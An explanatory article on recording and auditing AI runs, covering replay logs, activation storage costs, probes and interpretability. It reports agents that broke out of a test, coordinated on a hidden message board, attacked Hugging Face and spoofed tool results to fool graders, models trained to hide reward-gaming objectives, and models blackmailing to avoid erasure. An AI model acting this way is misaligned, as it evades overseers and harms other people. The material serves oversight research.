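A model's answer often depends on more than its weights and the user's prompt. The system prompt and the server's settings also matter, and an agent, which is a model that uses tools to work through a task, may have read web pages that have since changed. These are all part of the runtime state, which is everything besides the weights and the user's prompt that can affect a run. An investigator can recompute some of it, but the rest is lost unless somebody saved it.

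| Runtime state | Can an investigator recover it without a record? | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and KV cache | Yes, apart from rounding, by running the same tokens through the model again | Every token the model read or wrote |
| Sampler state | No | The seed and settings |
| Other requests in the batch | No | The size and layout of the batch at each step |
| Server, chip type, software version and settings | Only if the company keeps a history of its changes | A label for each, stored with the answer |
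| Hidden instructions and stored memory | Only if the company keeps old versions | The exact text the model received |
| Files | Only from a backup | The contents at the time the agent read them |
| Web pages and other tool results | Rarely | The text the tool returned |
| Messages from people or other agents | Only if the other side kept a copy | The message and when it arrived |
| Hardware errors | No | Checksums of the logits, to reveal a mismatch later |

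The KV cache takes up much more space than the text it comes from, but an investigator loses almost nothing when the server deletes it, because the model can recompute it from that text. There is also less need to record the random draws, because the recorded answer already shows which tokens they selected. A short web page that the model read may be far more important to save, because its contents can't be recomputed if nobody kept that version.

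Hidden instructions and stored memory are ordinary text, so they are easy to log, but the log has to contain the version the model received. Suppose a chatbot keeps a note that a user is vegetarian, and the user deletes the note in March. If an investigator replays a February conversation in April using the user's current notes, the model will receive a different input than it did in February.

Such additions can change a model's behavior a great deal. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI afterwards measured how often a model attacks computers outside its task during the same kind of test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) from OpenAI's products. This result is preliminary, comes from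 the company itself, and doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness. Still, an investigator who reran a customer's request without either could get a misleading picture of how the product behaves.

### Three faults outside the weights

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs the model.

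From August 5, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made this more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the software tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the earlier ones.

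A second fault came from a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. From August 25, an optimization meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault lasted until August 28 for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until September 2 for Sonnet 4.

The remaining fault was in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token. A workaround had hidden the error since December 2024. Engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic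 confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it also affected some requests to two other models. It does not report the share of requests affected by this fault or by the one that produced Thai words.

The compiler fault would be hard to find even with a good log. In the toy model, software that drops the most probable token would always answer "dog" with "purrs", even though the logits are correct. A forced replay on a working server would give "purrs" its usual 9.5%, so the investigator would probably attribute the answer to an unlucky draw. It would look suspicious only if it happened many times. The Thai word would be easier to trace, because a working server would give it almost no probability.

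The compiler fault also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The debugging tools therefore changed the behavior engineers were trying to observe. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic gives several reasons its engineers took weeks to find the causes. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to the load-balancing change made that day.

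Sorting the complaints by server and software version might have separated the three faults sooner. This would require a label on each answer but not the conversation, so it need not weaken users' privacy much. Anthropic has said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems and build better tools for investigating feedback. It also says it never lowers quality because of heavy demand. Users cannot check this, but a record of the settings behind each answer would let an auditor do so.

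### When a chip gets the arithmetic wrong

A processor can also return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Suppose the toy model is processing "dog" and a faulty circuit flips the sign bit of neuron A's activation, turning 1.5 into −1.5. The score for "barks" falls from 3 to −3 and the score for "purrs" from 0.75 to −0.75, so "purrs" now has the higher score even though the weights, the prompt and the software are correct.

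Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs to silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. That count leaves out any errors that nobody noticed, and it comes from training, so it doesn't show how often such errors affect answers to users.

A replay on a fault-free chip would produce "barks", and the investigator would have to explain why the original output differed. If the system is bitwise repeatable, saved checksums of the logits would show the step at which the two runs first differed. On an ordinary server, small hardware errors would be indistinguishable from rounding. Rerunning the input on the original chip may reproduce an error caused by a permanent defect, but a one-off error will not recur, so the investigator may never be able to confirm it.

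### Feeding the log back in

Programmers can use record and replay to study faults that appear once and then vanish. A program's behavior depends on its code and on outside inputs, such as keystrokes, files, network data and the time of day. A recorder saves each input and the point at which it arrived. During replay, whenever the program reads the clock or the network, it gets the saved data.

The debugger rr, which Mozilla first developed for the Firefox browser, works this way. It also has to control the order in which parallel parts of a program run, since a different order can change the result. The order of additions on a GPU causes the same problem for language models.

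Agents are well suited to record and replay because all information from the outside world reaches the model through the harness. The model outputs a request, the harness carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. If the harness logs each input in full, an investigator has everything the model read.

Some commercial software already does part of this. Temporal, a system for running long tasks, saves the result of each completed step. After a crash, it reruns the task's program from the beginning and supplies the saved results, which for an agent can include the model's answers. This doesn't rerun the model itself, so an investigator who wants the activations still needs the weights and a forced replay.

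Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee machine filter for no more than $30. The agent buys one for $24. A week later, the user sees a price of $34 on the shop's website and complains that the agent ignored the limit.

| Step | Original run | New run a week later | Replay from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the machine's model number in a file | The same, if nobody has edited the file | The harness supplies the recorded file |
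| 2 | It searches the shop for filters | The list may have changed | The harness supplies the recorded list |
| 3 | It opens a page that gives the price as $24 | The page now gives $34 | The harness supplies the page with $24 |
| 4 | It orders the filter | It finds the filter too expensive and orders nothing | The harness supplies the recorded confirmation, and no second order goes out |
| 5 | It tells the user that it spent $24 | It tells the user that it found no suitable filter | The model receives the same inputs as before |

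We can learn little about the complaint from the new run because from the third step on, the agent is reacting to a different page. The replay shows that the model read a price of $24 before it placed the order. A forced replay would also show how likely the model was to place that order.

An investigator can then edit the recorded page to show $34 and test how the agent would have treated the higher price. If the agent still orders the filter, the user had reason to worry, even though the complaint was mistaken. If it instead opens a page that the original agent never opened, the log contains no result for that page, so the investigator has to invent one or fetch the current page. Either can be informative, but from then on the run is a new experiment.

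The replay cannot show that the shop's page gave a price of $24, because the harness might have misread the page or somebody might have edited the log. It also cannot show that the shop received the order, only that the harness reported a confirmation. To check these things, an investigator needs records that someone else kept, such as the shop's own, or a copy of the network traffic stored on a machine the agent could not reach.

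### The records of the Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the records they worked with.

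They had two main sets of records. One was a copy of the agents' improvised message board, with 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

At first the transcripts were far from complete. OpenAI had chosen the early ones by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators had about 285 by their second visit. They took 15 messages about the attack and could find the author of only three, though OpenAI later found six. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every transcript that mentioned the message board. This time, the investigators' software traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them, and it probably identified the agent behind another six. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts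 cover slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board.

The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct it. They looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 10:00 at one entry and 10:20 ten entries later, they dated the entry halfway between to 10:10. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times one at a time and estimating each from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test drew more heavily on stretches with many known times, so errors may be larger elsewhere.

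Some of the agents' activity is missing from the transcripts. Each agent worked in a container, a closed-off computing environment, which sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the latest part of the agent's transcript, but any messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. One agent later found messages it had written and noted that it didn't remember sending them. The investigators estimated that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

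The agents also falsified some of the records. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to appear to have solved their tasks as intended. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, they had replaced a tool result with the output of a different command. One agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the result was "SPOOFTEST". The transcript correctly recorded what the model read, so a forced replay would reproduce the model's activations, but it would not show which command the computer had actually run.

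OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI means that no agent altered an entry after the harness had logged it. The investigators found no successful case of that either. They saw only obvious, small-scale tests of the falsification method, but acknowledge that better fakes would have been harder to notice.

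The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and they think it unlikely that anyone changed the copy much. But they had no transcripts from July 19, so they could not check what happened on the day when deletion would have been easiest.

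Even the intact records were too long for three people to read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they are not confident they would have caught a lie.

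### What the investigators could not rerun

About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. After the incident, OpenAI shut the model down, encrypted it and moved its saved versions to restricted storage. The outside investigators could not prompt it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either. These restrictions ruled out every kind of replay, though they were a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped break into another company. OpenAI appears to have kept the weights, so it could still allow a replay later.

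OpenAI gave some of the transcripts to the automated reviewer that checks risky actions in Codex, its programming product, and reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This test needs only the recorded text, but it can't show how the incident would have gone with the reviewer in place, because the agent would have done something else after its first dangerous action was blocked. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

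The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should find out, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. OpenAI investigated the second question itself and found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often during one of the model's training runs.

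To find out what the agents would have done in other circumstances, an investigator would have to run the model again in a realistic copy of its surroundings, which in July included the other agents. The investigator could replay one agent alone, because its transcript contains the messages it read. But if a changed condition led that agent to post a different message, the recorded replies would no longer fit, and the investigator would also have to run the agents that read the message.

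## What would it cost to record everything?

An investigator can recompute activations from a log of tokens, but only while someone can still run the model. Saving the activations during the original run would remove that condition and preserve the original rounding, but a large language model's activations take up more than a million times as much space as the text.

### The arithmetic for one model

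Meta's Llama 3.1 70B makes a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions. It has 80 layers, and each layer's output for one token is a list of 8,192 numbers. Inside each layer, the model also expands this list to 28,672 numbers before shrinking it again. At 2 bytes per number, one token produces:

layer outputs: 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB

inner activations: 80 × 28,672 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.6 MB

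That makes about 5.9 MB for a single word or part of one. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) do the same calculation for a 1,500-token text and get 1.97 GB for each type of layer activation, which is also 1.3 MB per token.

Saving the activations for a million tokens takes about 5.9 TB. The weights take up 140 GB, so the activations take up more space than the weights after about 24,000 tokens. A server that processes 1,000 tokens per second would have to save 5.9 GB every second, and a service that handled a trillion tokens a day would fill 5.9 million one-terabyte drives daily. These figures are underestimates because they leave out other intermediate values, such as the numbers that go into the attention calculation.

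The attention tables grow fastest. Each of the 80 layers has 64 attention heads, and for each token, every head produces one attention share for the token itself and one for each earlier token. The 1,000th token therefore adds 80 × 64 × 1,000 shares, or about 10 MB. From the 577th token on, a token's attention shares take up more space than its other activations.

| Length of text | Layer outputs and inner activations | Attention shares |
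|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 5.9 GB | 5.1 GB |
| 10,000 tokens | 59 GB | 512 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 590 GB | 51 TB |

A text ten times as long needs about 100 times as much space for the attention shares. *TokenSeek* (2026) describes the same pattern in training memory, where one part grows with the length of the text and another with the number of heads times the length squared. Saving only the inputs to the attention calculation avoids most of this growth, because they grow in proportion to the length of the text.

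### Saving the tokens and recomputing the rest

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token's ID fits in 4 bytes. Storing the IDs of a million tokens takes 4 MB, compared with 5.9 TB for their activations. A forced replay of the stored tokens then recovers the activations.

The investigator can avoid storing 5.9 TB of activations on disk by running the model, examining the activations as they appear and then discarding them. For each token, the model uses each of its 70 billion weights in about one multiplication and one addition, or about 140 billion operations in total. A million tokens therefore take about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. GPUs that together manage 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would need a little over two minutes, plus some time for attention if the texts are long.

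Someone has to keep the weights and the software for as long as they keep the logs. Each version of the model takes up only 140 GB, but permission may be harder to get than storage space, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident found.

Replayed activations can also differ slightly from the originals because of rounding. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes under one setup and ran them under others with different batch sizes and number formats. The probes were mostly stable, but two to nine times as many individual verdicts changed as the change in accuracy suggested. If five verdicts go from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, nine verdicts have changed, but accuracy drops by only one case. Recomputed activations are therefore good enough for statistics over many conversations, but less reliable for a close verdict on a single one.

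Whether storing or recomputing is cheaper depends on how often anyone will use the activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as computing them one more time. They planned to read the same activations repeatedly, so storing them made sense. A company's logs are different because nobody will examine most of the conversations. If storage costs a tenth as much as recomputing, saving everything is cheaper only if investigators would otherwise recompute more than a tenth of the activations.

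Storage also grows with the number of layers recorded. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, recommend storing activations when training a probe on one layer. They note that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, recommend regenerating them instead. They attribute the disagreement to the *Constitutional Classifiers++* probes reading several layers, which multiplies the storage needed.

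An auditor could also save the output of only some layers and recompute the rest. Saving every tenth layer's output in the example model would take 0.13 MB per token, about 45 times less than the full 5.9 MB. To see what happened in layer 37, the auditor would start from the saved output of layer 30 and run only seven layers. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) uses a related method to make a service faster. Its software saves the activations that enter certain groups of layers, for only a fraction of the tokens, and recomputes what it needs from those.

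### What research projects have stored

The largest published recordings come from Google DeepMind, which made them to train sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature matches something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a type of error.

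For the first Gemma Scope, in 2024, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of open models with up to 27 billion weights. They saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 22,500 TB) and used over a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3. The activations for eight billion tokens, from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-weight model, took up about 100 tebibytes. Training a single autoencoder on that model without delays required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so they built servers that let several training jobs share each read.

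The successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2025) puts the storage at about 110 petabytes, nearly five times as much as for the first version, and the total size of the trained autoencoders and related tools at over a trillion parameters. The researchers also trained tools that follow features across several layers. The computation for these normally grows with the square of the number of layers. They reduced this to roughly proportional growth, but trained the tools that span every layer only for the two smallest models.

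Neither project recorded everything. In each layer, the researchers trained autoencoders on the outputs of the attention heads, the inner calculation and the whole layer. They left out the long inner lists that make up most of the 5.9 MB in the Llama example. The researchers also chose which texts to record, whereas a service would have to record whatever its users sent. At 5.9 MB per token, the imaginary service with a trillion tokens a day would produce more than 50 times Gemma Scope 2's total every day.

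Smaller projects run into the same problem. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) saved every layer's output for short stretches of 10 to 100 tokens, which took up about 50 MB per example and about 1 TB in all. The model weights took up 840 GB, and the final results fit into 5 GB. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) stored about 3 TB. It reports that saving the activations slowed text generation substantially and that the whole job took several weeks to months.

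### Keeping less

Replacing each list of activations with a summary makes a recording smaller. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) kept only one number for each attention head's output, its geometric length, and two more for each layer. In the Llama example, this would take about 10.6 kB per token, about 560 times less than 5.9 MB. The summary shows how strongly a head acted on a token but not what it contributed. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, but they may affect the rest of the network quite differently.

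Another option is to save only the active features. For *Circuit Insights* (2025), researchers ran 24 million tokens through a model and stored the active features of Gemma Scope's transcoders. They needed about 12 GB per layer, or 500 bytes per token, and five hours on one GPU. But the recording omits anything the features don't capture. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders introduce errors and completely miss some features that larger ones find.

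A company could also save full activations for a random sample of conversations. Saving one in 1,000 would cut storage by a factor of 1,000 and still give good estimates of anything common, but it would probably miss rare problems. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000 and the sample contains 10,000 conversations, there is about a 90% chance that the sample includes no cases.

### Reading activations without storing them

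Companies that monitor activations in live services mostly have a probe read them during the run, then discard them. In the example model, the probe turns one layer's output, 16 kB per token, into a score. Kramár and colleagues show that even a fairly elaborate probe can update a running average with each new token, so it needs no record of the earlier activations.

Recording a model's activations slows it very little if engineers do it well. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured the delay from copying one layer's activations in a model with 7 billion weights. The delay was too small to detect with one request and 0.067% with eight at once, not counting the probe's own work. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) compared places to run the monitoring rules. A small model ran at only 35% to 49% of its normal speed when the rules ran on the server's main processor, partly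 because engineers first had to turn off some optimizations. It kept at least 96.4% of its speed when engineers captured the activations inside the compiled code and ran the rules on the GPU, and models with 8 to 32 billion weights slowed even less.

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, ran 1,000 classifiers at once and kept 97% to 98% of the server's normal throughput. Each classifier is a short logical rule, such as "feature 1 or feature 2, but not feature 3". For each feature, the software records only whether it was active at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice, so the rules can't use the order in which features appeared. The rules were right 80.5% of the time on average across 24 tasks, about one percentage point less than classifiers that could use some 16,000 features.

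Google now uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. According to Kramár and colleagues, the probe design they selected costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each request, and its weighted error rate is 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash. Using a probe first and sending only the uncertain cases to Flash produced slightly fewer errors than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap.

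The probe's design matters most when a harmful request is buried in a very long prompt. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful passage each score 5, the other 899,900 tokens each score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when its overall score is above zero. A probe that averages over all the tokens scores about −0.999 and misses the request. A probe that uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens scores 5 and raises the alarm.

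| How the probe combines its scores | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens (the selected design) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The selected design raises more false alarms on long prompts, probably because a long text is more likely to contain ten suspicious tokens. It also missed 42.5% of the attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Training a probe on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations didn't fit into the chips' memory.

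To catch requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe and sends only suspicious conversations to a second filter, which takes more computation. Cunningham and colleagues report that this needs 40 times less computation than checking every conversation with a language model, and that the whole system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. A flag could also trigger a full recording. If flagged conversations were of average length, the service with a trillion tokens a day would then need about 3,000 TB a day instead of 5.9 million, but it would not record any conversation the filters missed.

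A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that developers almost always train probes on artificial conversations, because labelled real ones are scarce for the behavior they most want to detect. If a new concern comes up a year later, the old scores will be of little use, but an investigator with the tokens and the weights can train a new probe and run it over the old conversations.

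### Every value in one run, or every possible run

Even with unlimited storage, we could record only the runs that have taken place. The toy model that reads "dog" or "cat" has two possible inputs, so the table of its activations shows everything it can do. If it read prompts of ten tokens, it would have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible inputs, and a computer could still try them all in an instant.

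Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows 128,256<sup>10</sup> different ten-token prompts, or about 10<sup>51</sup>. Trying them all at a billion prompts per second would take more than 10<sup>34</sup> years. Real prompts are often far longer, and the model can take in about 128,000 tokens, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). Most possible prompts are gibberish, but an auditor can't ignore them, because some known attacks work by adding a meaningless string of characters to a harmful request.

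The weights determine the model's scores for any prompt, so an auditor who has them has the whole mechanism. But a recording shows only what the mechanism did with particular inputs. Suppose a model writes safe code unless the prompt contains a certain six-word phrase. An auditor could save every activation exactly from a million ordinary conversations without recording a run that contained the phrase.

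To learn about prompts nobody has tried, the auditor needs conclusions that hold for many inputs at once. Such conclusions are easy to find in the toy model. Neuron B subtracts the first number of a pair from the second and replaces a negative result with zero. The auditor can therefore tell, without running the model, that neuron B stays at zero for every animal whose first number is at least as large as its second, including animals outside the vocabulary. Rules like this are much harder to find in a network with 70 billion weights.

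## Does this access make a network auditable?

Full access lets an auditor test an explanation of a network's behavior far more strictly than a biologist can test an explanation of an animal's behavior. But someone still has to come up with the explanation, and complete data helps less with that than one might expect.

### The chip that neuroscience could not explain

The best evidence for this comes from a computer chip. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. An early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had photographed the chip and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. Their simulator ran the original games and gave the state of every transistor and wire at every moment. Jonas and Kording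 therefore had most of the advantages on Olah's list. They knew all the wiring, could record every part without noise, and could break any transistor and start again with an intact chip.

They treated starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviors of one animal.

| What they did | What they found | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
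| Disabled one transistor at a time | All three games needed 1,560 of them, while 186 mattered to just one game | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few responded strongly to brightness | The examples they checked had no direct role in setting it |
| Averaged the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
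| Tested whether activity in one region predicted later activity in another | Some real influences | The test also missed some obvious ones |
| Reduced all the recordings to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | This doesn't show how the chip processes information |

None of the analyses produced anything like the satisfactory explanation of the chip that engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers), and moves on to the next. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

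Each of the 186 transistors does a simple job, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need while it started up. Someone who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors. An auditor could make the same mistake by switching off a neuron, finding that a language model stops flattering its users, and calling that neuron a flattery neuron.

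People often cite the worm *C. elegans* as a similar example. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, but nobody can yet fully explain its behavior. The worm is weaker evidence than the chip, though, because biologists still can't read the strength of its connections from the wiring or record all its neurons at once. More access might still let them explain the worm's behavior, but it could not have helped with the chip, because researchers already had complete access to it.

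### Were the methods at fault?

Jonas and Kording think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with current approaches. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the experimenters had controlled which instruction the chip was carrying out, for instance by having it repeat one addition. A better theory would also have helped, since a researcher who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

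This reply is convincing only if new methods explain more with the same access. Researchers can test this on neural networks, because they could read every weight and activation long before they could use them to explain much. Jonas and Kording themselves noted in 2017 that the more complex artificial networks were still completely opaque.

One of the newer methods is circuit tracing, which *Circuit Tracing* introduces and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works as follows:

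1. Researchers train a transcoder with 30 million features, few of which are active at once.
2. They run the model on one prompt and note which features are active. They take the attention patterns unchanged from the original model, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's imitation is off.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. After they remove the weak contributions, what remains is an "attribution graph".
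4. They group related features by hand and label the groups.
5. They strengthen or suppress these features in the original model to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". A more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" was also active. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The neuroscience methods never identified an intermediate step in the chip that an experimenter could swap for another with a predictable result.

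But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Nobody can interpret the corrections in step 2. The graphs also don't explain why an attention head draws on one word rather than another.

One case shows both the value of the method and this gap. The model had to work out a cosine that it could not calculate, and the user suggested an answer. The model wrote out steps that led to that answer, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written steps changed to match. An auditor who read only the text could have mistaken these steps for a real calculation. However, the graph could not show why the model had used the suggestion, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find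 before they looked, which an auditor often lacks.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a problem that nobody had described to them. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It then exploited others that the training had never rewarded, for example by ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. This suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

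Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. The team that failed could only send prompts to the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data. This is good evidence that more access helps, but it doesn't establish how much the weights contributed. The training data included the invented documents, so a team could have found the objective by searching them, without reading any activations. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the outcome.

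Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with circuit tracing. One feature, which represented the reward-model biases, was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the same prompts without that format. Training had apparently tied the objective to the model's role as an assistant. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability that the model would begin an extra verse from about 48% to 12%, so the model was using the objective visible in its activations.

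However, the researchers already knew the objective, which made the feature much easier to recognise. They warn that their method would very likely miss important problems in other models. If it finds nothing wrong, an auditor should be only slightly more confident that a model is safe.

### Comparing auditing tools on 56 models

Human teams can play such a game only once per model, because they can't forget the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent to repeat the search thousands of times with different tools. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviors, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. They made four models for each behavior by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

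The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each search, and the search counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, making it write the user's next message, or making it continue plain text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
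| The same three, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Adding a vector to the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use activations. They still need more access than most users have, since an ordinary chat window doesn't let users write the start of the model's reply. One of the planted behaviors was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and none of the tools that used activations helped find it. But when made to write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behavior in 29 of 32 searches.

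Tools that used activations helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to admit their behavior, they lowered the rate by more than three percentage points. They did help in individual cases. For one model that argued against regulating AI, chatting alone succeeded in 1 of 16 searches. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, raised it to 14. Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a second model's help, succeeded in 15.

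The agent often had the right evidence but failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Similarly, the analyses of the chip picked up the clock signal but did not explain how the processor worked. The agent also followed false leads because the honesty vector made models admit to faults they didn't have.

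Sheshadri and colleagues expect some of these difficulties to shrink as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when they used it. They also note that behaviors planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Their results are therefore better evidence about today's tools and agents than about how much information the activations contain.

### Restarting a model in the middle of its reasoning

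An auditor may already know what a model did and want to know why. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which allows an experiment that nobody can do with an animal. The auditor gives the model its saved reasoning up to a certain sentence and lets it continue from there many times.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* with a scenario in which a company plans to erase an AI assistant at five o'clock. The assistant reads in the company's emails that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him, and their reasoning often includes statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A reader might naturally conclude that a wish to survive caused the blackmail.

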